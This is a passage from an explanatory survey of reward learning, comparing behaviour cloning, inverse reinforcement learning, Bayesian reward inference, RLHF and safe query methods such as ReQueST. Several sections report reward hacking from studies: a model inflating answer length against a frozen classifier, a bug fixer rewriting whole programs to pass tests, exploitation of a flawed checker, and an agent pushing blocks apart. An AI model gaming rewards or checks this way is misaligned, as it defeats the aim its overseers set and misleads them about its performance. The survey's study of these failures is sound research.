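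Human slips are a further problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a copier that must learn the demonstrator's error-free behavior from recordings with occasional random errors. The number of recordings it needs can grow by a factor of (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the chance of a slip at each step and H is the number of steps. If the demonstrator slips 5% of the time, this factor is about 190 for a task of 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. If the copier can ask the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, the number grows only polynomially. These are worst cases, but human demonstrators do slip, so the optimistic theory probably fits one language model copying another better than it fits a robot copying a person.

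### The first direct comparison

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng compared inferring a goal with copying on a 128-by-128 grid. They divided the grid into 64 regions, each with a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward of random size. Moves failed 30% of the time, sending the agent in a random direction. The demonstrator followed the best policy, and the apprentice had one feature per region but didn't know the rewards.

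It was compared with three methods that copied the demonstrator. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in any square the demonstrator had visited, and moved at random elsewhere. The second took the demonstrator's most common action in each region, and the third chose actions at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrator took them in that region.

The number of demonstrations ranged from one to 100,000. The apprentice came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while the square-by-square copier needed far more. The two regional copiers did better than the square-by-square copier at first, but they never reached the demonstrator's level because a single rule for 256 squares is too crude to navigate by. The apprentice needed even fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which regions held rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

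The apprentice had to estimate 64 numbers, while the square-by-square copier had to learn an action for each of 16,384 squares. But the test also favoured the apprentice, which had an exact model of the grid and an exact planner, neither of which the copiers used. The true reward was a weighted sum of the same features the apprentice was given. Abbeel and Ng also scored the apprentice by the best policy in its collection, which someone without the true reward couldn't have reliably identified. The experiment shows that inference can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed once someone has supplied good features and a model of the environment.

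Their driving simulator is weaker evidence, since it didn't compare the apprentice with a copier or a hand-written reward. It does show that the apprentice closely matched its demonstrator. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane and 20% in the middle one, and the apprentice 60% and 23%, with almost no collisions. In the "nasty" style, the apprentice was colliding 13.3% of the time and the demonstrator 11.7%. The match was about as close for the other three styles: keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid other cars, driving off-road on the right but coming back to hit other cars, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic.

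### A language-model test with eight features

A 2026 experiment on language models includes all three options. PARED, introduced by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infers a reward from example answers. Despite the title, the examples came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which answered each question once for adults and once for children. The apprentice was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The method has four steps:

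1. Describe each answer by eight features: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length.
2. Fit a simple classifier to tell the demonstrator's answers from the apprentice's own. It weighs the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can read its 44 weights.
3. Train the apprentice by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more an answer looks like the demonstrator's to the classifier, and a penalty for straying far from the model it started as.
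4. Refit the classifier on the apprentice's recent answers as training continues.

Copying here means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the demonstrator's answers word by word. The hand-written reward was the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model on held-out prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the two results disagreed. Win rates exclude ties, so 50% means no improvement.

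| Test | Copying | Inferred reward alone | Copying, then inferred reward | Copying, then hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% | – |
| Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Qwen, other prompts and demonstrator | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% | – |

In the first row, copying beats the inferred reward used alone, and combining the two beats both. Training the copied model on the hand-written reward for the same number of steps made it worse, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Without copying first, the hand-written reward reached 72.4%, about the same as the inferred one. But the hand-written reward ignored topics and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning the weights. Another baseline, DPO, trains the model directly to prefer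 the demonstrator's answers to a fixed set of the model's own earlier ones. It reached 82.0% after copying, and its margin of error overlaps with PARED's.

With 500 demonstrations, copying had so little effect that the model trained by copying won only 46.9% of the time for adults. The inferred reward did better in that setting, consistent with the gridworld result that inference helps most when demonstrations are scarce.

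The transfer tests are less consistent, and no ordering of the methods holds in every row. For Gemma 3-4B, a Google model, the hand-written reward won clearly, and the gain from PARED came mostly from answers to children. When training began without copying, Gemma's answers moved only about 10% closer to the demonstrator's in feature space, compared with about 69% for Qwen on the same prompts. In the last row, where the prompts came from the UltraFeedback dataset and the demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, the inferred reward did best with no copying. The judge was a single language model, and the margins of error leave out variation between training runs.

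The inferred reward also helps without training, but less. The answer it scored highest among 16 from a different model beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time.

### What happened when the classifier stopped learning

Wiliński and colleagues also froze the classifier after its first fit and trained the copied Qwen model against it. The frozen reward scored longer answers higher because the demonstrator's answers had been longer than the original model's. The average answer then grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated the apprentice's answers as more demonstrator-like than the demonstrator's own in about 92% of comparisons, but the apprentice's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% from copying alone.

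With regular refitting, answers stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked about as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen classifier and 84.6% for a refitted one. With length removed, the refitted reward also reached 84.6% without copying. One badly chosen feature may therefore explain part of copying's lead over the inferred reward in the first row of the table, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the judging took place in a separate batch.

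The researchers could trace the problem to length because the reward was a short list of named weights. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) argues more generally for keeping the reward separate from the trained model, so that people can inspect, correct and reuse it. It is a position paper without experiments, and the length study is a small example in its favour. Readable weights didn't prevent the exploitation, though, because somebody still had to inspect them.

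### When the goal can be checked

Writing the reward by hand is the best option when a program can check whether the task succeeded. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three training signals on mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions, using three models. A reward for correct final answers did best in all nine comparisons. The version of the inferred reward that scores only the finished answer beat copying in seven of the nine. Its lead was wide in mathematics (85.8% against 70.1% for one model) and usually a point or two elsewhere.

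Checkable goals are rarely the whole goal, however. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in short programs. Rewarding it only for passing the tests made it rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Copying human fixes kept the edits small but did little for accuracy. A reward inferred from the human fixes alone also did little for accuracy. The paper's explanation is that demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but correctness only implicitly. This is a problem for the idea that demonstrations reveal intent, since all of those programmers were trying to make the program work.

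The solution multiplies the two signals, so an answer gets no reward unless it passes the tests, and a passing answer gets more reward the more human it looks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as those people make. In an arithmetic task with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone taught the model to exploit the flaw. Adding the demonstrations raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation. The inferred reward helped there because it covered what the hand-written reward left out.

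### The case for copying

A copier is trained to do what the demonstrator would probably do rather than to maximise a reward, so its training doesn't favour strange behaviour that happens to score best under a slightly wrong reward. It also picks up precautions that nobody thought to list. If a driver slows down near schools, a copier with a camera can learn to slow down there too, whereas an apprentice with no feature for schools may treat the slowing as noise.

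Wiliński and colleagues give an example in which a child asks how to use a pipe as a weapon and then asks about using an animal. The starting model called the second idea unethical but went back to suggesting uses for the pipe. The model trained to copy a demonstrator declined and told the child to talk to a trusted adult. The model that added an inferred reward to this copying did the same and also suggested non-violent alternatives. This is a single conversation chosen for illustration, but it shows that a model can pick up caution from a demonstrator without anyone writing a rule.

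That caution is dependable only in situations like the demonstrated ones. Once a copier drifts into an unfamiliar situation, its next action is more or less a guess, which isn't cautious at 25 metres per second. A copier also reproduces a demonstrator's recklessness as faithfully as their caution.

### Is apprenticeship learning a kind of mimicry?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that inferring a goal is closer to copying the person than it looks. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a game between a learner and a judge who tries to tell the learner from the human demonstrator. In each round, the judge finds a rule that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from everything the learner has tried so far, and the learner looks for behaviour that the rule would classify as the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng call this rule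 a reward function, but it could equally be called a human-detector. Christiano concludes that the method directly imitates the demonstrator, will never outperform them, and will reproduce every quirk that shows up in the features.

When the learner mixes policies to match the demonstrator's feature totals, it mimics the demonstrator, faults included, as it did in Syed and Schapire's simulator. But if a person instead picks one of those policies by hand, the result may be better than a mimic, since some of them can beat an imperfect demonstrator.

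The results on compounding errors mostly concern one kind of copying, behaviour cloning, which learns to predict actions from a fixed set of recordings. Apprenticeship learning is much more like interactive copying, in which Eva judges Arthur on his own behaviour, in whatever states he gets himself into. This gives him a signal about his mistakes that behaviour cloning doesn't provide.

Even there, the mathematics partly supports Christiano. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of an IRL method, so a model that has only copied text already contains an implicit reward for each token. When they extracted that reward and trained the model further on it, the model consistently did better on instruction-following tests. Copying and inferring can therefore yield the same reward from the same demonstrations, and the improvement comes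 from then optimising that reward.

PARED is almost exactly Eva's game, and its paper describes it as classical adversarial imitation. Yet when training started from the copied Qwen model, the distance in feature space between the model's answers and the demonstrator's roughly tripled, while the judge's ratings improved. The gain therefore can't be explained simply as better mimicry of the eight features. It may reflect a closer match to the demonstrator's aim or only to the judge's taste, and the experiment can't separate the two.

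Christiano also points out a failure that both approaches share. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game and the learner can't. Eva may learn to recognize the human by the star collecting, and Arthur will then chase stars and score badly, even if he could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano suggests that the human inspect Eva's rule, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again. The demonstrator then has to play in a way the learner can follow, instead of just playing well.

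He doesn't think mimicry is limited to human-level performance, since demonstrators can use AI systems to do more than a person could alone. He thinks the bigger problem is that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the goal by other means.

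## How do demonstrations and feedback combine into one belief about the goal?

Most of the methods so far end with a single reward function or a single way of behaving, even when the evidence fits several goals. A Bayesian apprentice instead keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible goal. It starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Each time the person does something, it multiplies each goal's probability by how likely that behaviour would be under that goal, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

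In the earlier lane-changing example, we assumed how often each kind of driver moves back to the right. A real apprentice has to derive such frequencies from the goals themselves, so it needs a model of how people choose.

### People as noisy choosers

The usual model is *noisy rationality*, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice under θ).

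The apprentice turns this into a probability by dividing it by the sum of the same expression over everything the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely whatever the goal, so the belief never changes. When β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option, so a single choice practically rules out every goal under which another option would have been better. The apprentice learns quickly this way, but one mistake by the person could eliminate the true goal.

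The choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so options worth 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as options worth 102 and 100. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. An apprentice therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a person cares a lot about the outcome or chooses carefully.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a justification for the exponential form. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The formula is then the distribution that assumes nothing else about them, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when little is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

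### A two-goal example

Suppose a household robot is learning to cross a room with a rug. The person mainly wants either to keep the rug clean (goal A) or to have the robot arrive quickly (goal B). The robot starts with even odds between the two goals and assumes β = 1.

The person demonstrates by walking around the rug. Going around is worth 2 under A and 0 under B, while walking straight across is worth 0 under A and 1 under B. So

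P(around | A) = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

P(around | B) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. With β = 0.1 the same demonstration would have raised it only to 0.54, and with β = 5 to 0.99.

Next, the robot shows the person two ways of carrying a tray through the room and asks which is better. The one they pick is worth 1 more than the other under A and 1 less under B. A person with goal A would pick it 73% of the time and a person with goal B 27% of the time, so the probability of A becomes

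(0.77 × 0.73) / (0.77 × 0.73 + 0.23 × 0.27) ≈ 0.90.

The order of the two pieces of evidence doesn't change the answer, because the robot only multiplies. But multiplying assumes that, once the goal is fixed, each choice is independent of the others. If the person walks around the rug out of habit, ten demonstrations are hardly better evidence than one, yet the robot would count all ten separately and become almost certain.

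### A belief over whole reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir extended this reasoning from a short list of goals to every possible reward function in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). To show why a single answer isn't enough, they describe a demonstrator who keeps returning to one state, from which the next move leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. The reward might be in that state or in either of the other two.

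In their model, the value of an action is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking it and then behaving optimally, so an action can be good because of where it leads. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and doesn't change strategy along the way.

The designer can add outside knowledge through the prior. If most places probably carry no reward, the prior can favour rewards near zero. In a dungeon game, it stops mattering whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure, so the prior can make similar situations likely to have similar rewards.

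The algorithm can't list every reward function, so it takes a random walk through them and spends more time at the more probable ones. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One learned by reinforcement learning but stopped before reaching the optimum, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method estimated the true rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm, and its policies lost less reward.

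Ramachandran and Amir prove that an apprentice with a fixed belief loses the least reward on average by following the best policy for the *mean* reward function under that belief. Suppose the household robot, now 90% sure of goal A, finds a shortcut worth 1 under A and −20 under B. If it considered only the more likely goal, it would take the shortcut. But the shortcut's mean reward is 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1.1, so the robot does better to stay put if that is worth 0. The theorem doesn't cover whether the robot should gather more information before acting.

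### What taxi drivers want

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied noisy rationality to whole routes. They began with Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the apprentice match the demonstrator's feature totals. Many different mixtures of behaviour satisfy it, and their method picks the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly and so adds no preferences beyond those the match requires. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

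P(route) ∝ exp(w · f(route)),

where f(route) adds up the features along the route. This is the noisy-rationality formula again, with β absorbed into the weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the demonstrators' feature totals with the totals its current model predicts. It raises the weight on a feature that the demonstrators collected more of than predicted, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the totals agree.

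Ramachandran and Amir score one action at a time, which gives different probabilities from scoring whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. One leaves home by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then divide. Scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Scoring turn by turn gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, and these probabilities change for the drive home. Turn-by-turn scoring can also make the best route less probable than a worse one just because the best route has more junctions.

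The test data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points.

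The model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for turn-by-turn scoring and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement over turn-by-turn scoring was statistically significant but small, so most of the gain over predicting the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences by either method.

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of reward weights, which Ziebart and colleagues fitted to all 25 drivers together, so it doesn't produce a belief about the reward. But it also gives every route a probability, and they used these probabilities to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. In one case, a driver heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of three destinations in the east, so the model divided the remaining probability between the other two, mostly according to how often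 people went to each.

### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon and colleagues show that the noisy-rationality formula can also apply when a person presses a robot's off switch, which is neither a demonstration nor a comparison of two behaviours. The designer must first state what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each of those options stands for.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the apprentice compares |
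|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | That route with all the others |
| Picks one of two behaviours | Pick the other | The two behaviours |
| Pushes the robot's arm to correct it | Push it differently, or not at all | The motions that would result from each push |
| Rates the behaviour good or bad | Give the opposite rating | What the robot did with what the person expected |
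| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping there with finishing the planned motion |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | The routes that fit each instruction |

Suppose the household robot starts across the rug and the person switches it off. If stopping is worth 1 more than continuing under goal A and 1 less under goal B, the calculation is the same as for the tray, and the probability of A rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The robot stops, and it can use the updated probability next time.

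Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how it did compared with their expectations. Praise for a clumsy first attempt therefore means "better than I expected", and an apprentice that treated it as a fixed amount of reward would overvalue clumsiness. The meaning of an instruction also depends on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

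Models other than the exponential formula suit some kinds of feedback better. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating on a scale as a noisy judgment of value that falls between two cut-off points, which need not be evenly spaced. In its model of stop commands, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate. Both models give the probability of the feedback under a given reward function, which is all that Bayes' rule needs from a feedback model.

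The risk is that the designer is wrong about which options the person had. If furniture had blocked the way across the rug, the person would have walked around the rug under either goal, so the demonstration would be no evidence about the goal. A robot that didn't notice the furniture would still update its belief from 0.5 to 0.77. A later section covers errors in the assumed model of the person, which can do much more damage.

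Designers can also interpret more of a person's choices. Jeon and colleagues point out that somebody who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it by hand, which suggests that a small correction wouldn't have been enough. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses when a person steps in as well as the correction itself, by constructing comparisons among the robot's actions leading up to it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives β a separate value for each feature in each question, since a person comparing two motions may watch the speed and ignore the distance to the table.

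### What each kind of evidence contributes

Feedback can cover behaviour that nobody can demonstrate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes that robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, and that people can't or won't demonstrate every situation a machine might meet. It also cites a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Their own driving would be misleading evidence of what they want from the car, but they could still watch two simulated drives and pick the gentler one.

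A comparison between two options conveys at most one *bit* of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so an apprentice that started with comparisons alone would need many of them. Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form a rough belief and then comparisons to refine it, so the robot can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. In the method proposed in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the person moves a slider to show how much better one option is. Without noise, the robot learns from a plain choice only that one option is worth at least as much as the other, but from a slider position between the extremes it learns the size of the gap relative to the person's own scale.

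Baur and colleagues combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops into one belief about the reward. In a small grid world, demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path and little information elsewhere. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but sometimes made the estimates too high for squares that were only on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the area around it, and stops mainly marked places to avoid.

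Using all four kinds together usually helped. On a scale where 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, the combination scored 100 in a grid with a cliff, compared with 80 for demonstrations alone. But in a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 116 and the combination 94. The combination also had more feedback in total, and when the researchers held the total fixed in the grids, one informative kind often beat a mixture.

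They also corrupted each kind of feedback in turn without telling the apprentice. In two of the grids, it kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but only 38% in one grid and 50% in the other when the demonstrations were. Additional feedback therefore gives some protection against a mistaken model of the person, but less when the mistake concerns the kind of feedback the apprentice relies on most. All the feedback was simulated, and real people's mistakes may be harder to handle.

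### Learning to outperform the teacher

Syed and Schapire showed in 2007 that an apprentice can beat its demonstrator if the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. Brown, Goo and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a ranking of demonstrations in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Their method, T-REX, takes poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give more total reward to the better demonstration in each pair, using the noisy-rationality formula for two options. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well on the learned reward.

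The ranking rules out the all-zero reward, which would score every demonstration the same. More importantly, the network can learn what improves from the bad attempts to the mediocre ones and extend the trend. If a player who breaks 5 bricks ranks below one who breaks 20, a policy that breaks 200 should rank higher still.

The main test used eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained program. The researchers hid the score from the reward network. The apprentice beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. In *Breakout*, for example, it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32. In *Hero* it scored 0 against 13,235. In *Q\*bert* it scored 32,346 against 800 by using a repeatable trick that lured an enemy off the edge of the board. This trick never appeared in the demonstrations, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game, so the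 result looks more like luck than a correct reading of intent.

Those rankings came from the true scores. Paid online workers who ranked the demonstrations from videos ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, and the apprentice still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Given correctly ranked recordings of human novices, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games. A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), showed that the apprentice outperforms the demonstrator if the error in the learned reward is small enough. T-REX therefore depends on how well the trend continues beyond the demonstrations, which can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

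### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

T-REX built on a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games from thousands of human comparisons between short clips. The approach, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became prominent when developers applied it to language models. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and say which they prefer.
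2. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the preferred outputs, using the noisy-rationality formula for two options.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that score well.

RLHF makes the same kind of inference on a much larger scale, but its standard form doesn't keep a belief over possible goals. Jeon and colleagues note that work with neural-network rewards computes only the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the one reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. In the rug example, that would mean replacing "77% A" with "A" after one demonstration. With the other goal ruled out, there would be no reason to be careful about the shortcut that is worth −20 under it.

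RLHF also combines different people's goals into one. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer blunt answers and 40% firmly prefer gentle ones. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward model scores blunt answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. It would learn the same scores from identical raters who all slightly prefer blunt answers and choose noisily. Because the reward model can't distinguish disagreement between people from noise in one person's choices, the trained model leans towards bluntness for everybody. Ziebart's taxi model pooled its drivers in a similar way, but this matters less for predicting typical routes than for helping a particular user.

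A chatbot trained this way can still respond to what a user tells it, but it has no explicit probabilities for what that user wants. The method therefore doesn't show how uncertain the chatbot is or which reply from the user would change its estimate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) represents some of this uncertainty. Its reward model takes a few example preferences at the time of use and returns a probability distribution for how likely one response is to be preferred to another. The distribution covers only one pair of responses at a time, not the user's goal as a whole.

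### Putting the intent into words

A learned reward may also fail because it describes the wrong things. A robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush may learn to value paintbrushes, even though the person wanted art supplies. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to state the intent in words and then applies the old reward to new objects.

The robot first learns a reward function by maximum-entropy IRL. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then receives the person's demonstrations and default motions in the same scenes, both described in terms such as the distance between two objects. It proposes three possible motives for the difference, in order of likelihood. When new objects appear, the reward function stays the same, and GPT-4o uses the motives to match each object with one from training or mark it as irrelevant. If the intent is to pack art supplies, GPT-4o matches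 modelling clay with the paintbrush, so the robot scores packing the clay as it would packing the brush. GPT-4o marks a toothbrush as irrelevant, despite its similar name and shape.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used just over 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing, and measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two motions the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 20% for the backpack and the drawer and by 7% for the other two tasks. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no stated intent. The last comparison is the most useful because it shows that the inferred intent helped beyond the language model's common sense.

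In a small test of two tasks on a physical robot arm, the method favoured packing the clay and putting away an iPhone, as intended. The robot chose among four candidate motions at a time.

GIFT ranks its three motives but gives them no probabilities. A paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" about equally well, but only the first motive includes clay. A Bayesian apprentice would be unsure about the clay and could ask, whereas GIFT has no calibrated confidence and no way to abstain. Amin and colleagues add that the language model's motives vary unpredictably in generality, which changes what counts as similar. The method also relied on clean written descriptions of every object, which a robot working from its own camera might not have.

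## How can an apprentice learn safely, and from few questions, before it acts?

To be safe to deploy, an apprentice needs more than a belief over goals that records what it still doesn't know. It also has to learn about dangers that nobody wants it to encounter, recognise when it has enough evidence to stop asking questions, and stay within certain limits even if it has inferred the wrong goal. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. For example, an apprentice may recognise every cliff but misjudge which route its owner prefers, or it may know the preferred route but run a high risk of going over the edge because the demonstrator ran the same risk.

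### Learning about danger without meeting it

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds out that a state is bad by entering it. Demonstrations avoid this, but competent drivers rarely show what happens off the road. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking the person about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, has five steps:

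1. Model the surroundings. The apprentice trains a model on recordings of the environment, which carry no rewards, until it can predict what follows each action.
2. Imagine some behaviour. The apprentice uses the model to compose short sequences of states and actions that would be useful to ask about.
3. Ask the person, who labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. Each label stands for a fixed reward.
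4. Retrain. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average is the new reward model. The process returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. Deploy. The apprentice searches its model for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again.

Ideally, step 2 would choose behaviour by its *value of information*, the expected improvement in the apprentice's later decisions. That would mean working out how the apprentice would perform after every possible answer to every possible question, which is far too much computation. ReQueST uses four simpler criteria and produces one imagined behaviour for each in every round:

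- Uncertain: the four networks disagree about it, so a label is likely to change the reward model.
- High-scoring: the reward model rates it best. If the person disagrees, the model has been overvaluing something that the apprentice would have exploited.
- Low-scoring: the reward model rates it worst. This adds examples of danger, which are scarce in ordinary recordings.
- Novel: it is unlike anything the person has labelled so far. This helps early on, when disagreement between the networks is a poor guide.

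For each criterion, the apprentice looks for the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) is the score on that criterion and p(τ) is how likely the behaviour is according to the model of the surroundings. A large λ keeps the behaviour realistic, while a small one allows strange scenes that may be more informative but harder for a person to judge.

A simple navigation task shows how the high-scoring criterion works. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach a goal region, and the reward model wrongly gave higher rewards to positions further in that direction. The high-scoring queries therefore showed positions in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before the apprentice had moved.

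### Tests with simulated and real people

In that task, the apprentice started near the goal during training but next to a trap in deployment. After training with ReQueST, it recognised all the unsafe states and never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two baselines that asked only about their own behaviour in the training environment. Neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

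This comparison illustrates the idea better than it measures its practical value. The baselines rarely got near the trap in training, while ReQueST could ask about any point on the map. The researchers also gave ReQueST the rules for how the agent moves. When deployment started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

A car-racing game was a harder test because the apprentice had to learn a model of the game from images. ReQueST again beat the baselines, and removing the low-scoring queries reduced its performance more than removing any other kind. It also did much better than asking about random behaviour generated by the same learned model, so the criteria for choosing questions mattered as well as the ability to generate behaviour to ask about.

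*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The apprentice saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to collect data for the model, and judging imagined clips took only another 10 hours. The contractors drew a curve of the reward over time rather than labelling single steps. The curve rose as the apprentice approached an apple and went negative near the edge.

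The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them from mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

However, with the simpler good, neutral and unsafe labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. The reward curves also gave the agent an incentive to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written bonus for eating the apple, so part of the goal did not come from human feedback.

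In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined a standard agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of imagined clips. It still bumped into the blocks fairly often when the arena was small.

### Is it safe to collect the data?

ReQueST needs recordings to train its model before it can generate hypothetical behavior. Reddy and colleagues made theirs by having the agent act at random, which would be dangerous in a real car. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the agent takes this risk only once, and they also suggest using safe demonstrations or recordings of past failures. Reusing the model spreads the risk over more tasks, but accidents can still happen while the agent is acting at random to make the recordings.

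Rahtz and colleagues tested whether safe recordings are enough. They removed every recording that contained a fall or contact with a block, retrained the model and collected new feedback on clips it generated. The final agent was about as safe as before.

This works because people can mark the approach to the edge as bad, but some dangers come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where everything is fine until the gripper opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises. The method also needs people who can explore safely, and there may be very few who can do so in helicopter aerobatics. It also assumes that a person can recognise the danger in a clip, which may stop being true if AI systems find subtler ways to tamper with their own rewards.

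*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with ReQueST, which has to search for informative behaviour again after every round of feedback and needs the person to stay available throughout. In the paper's method, DROPJ, the person plays for a few minutes inside the learned model of the environment, deliberately including some unsafe driving. The person then compares pairs of clips from those sessions and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. In experiments with real users, generating clips this way took much less computation than the alternatives and sometimes led to better performance in deployment.

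The reasons change how strongly each comparison counts. If one clip is better only because the car gets further, the training label might be 0.75. If the other clip is unsafe, the label might be 1. Under the noisy-rationality formula, a label of 0.75 is best fit by a difference in total reward of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. No finite difference fits a label of 1 perfectly, so training keeps pushing the two clips' total rewards further apart.

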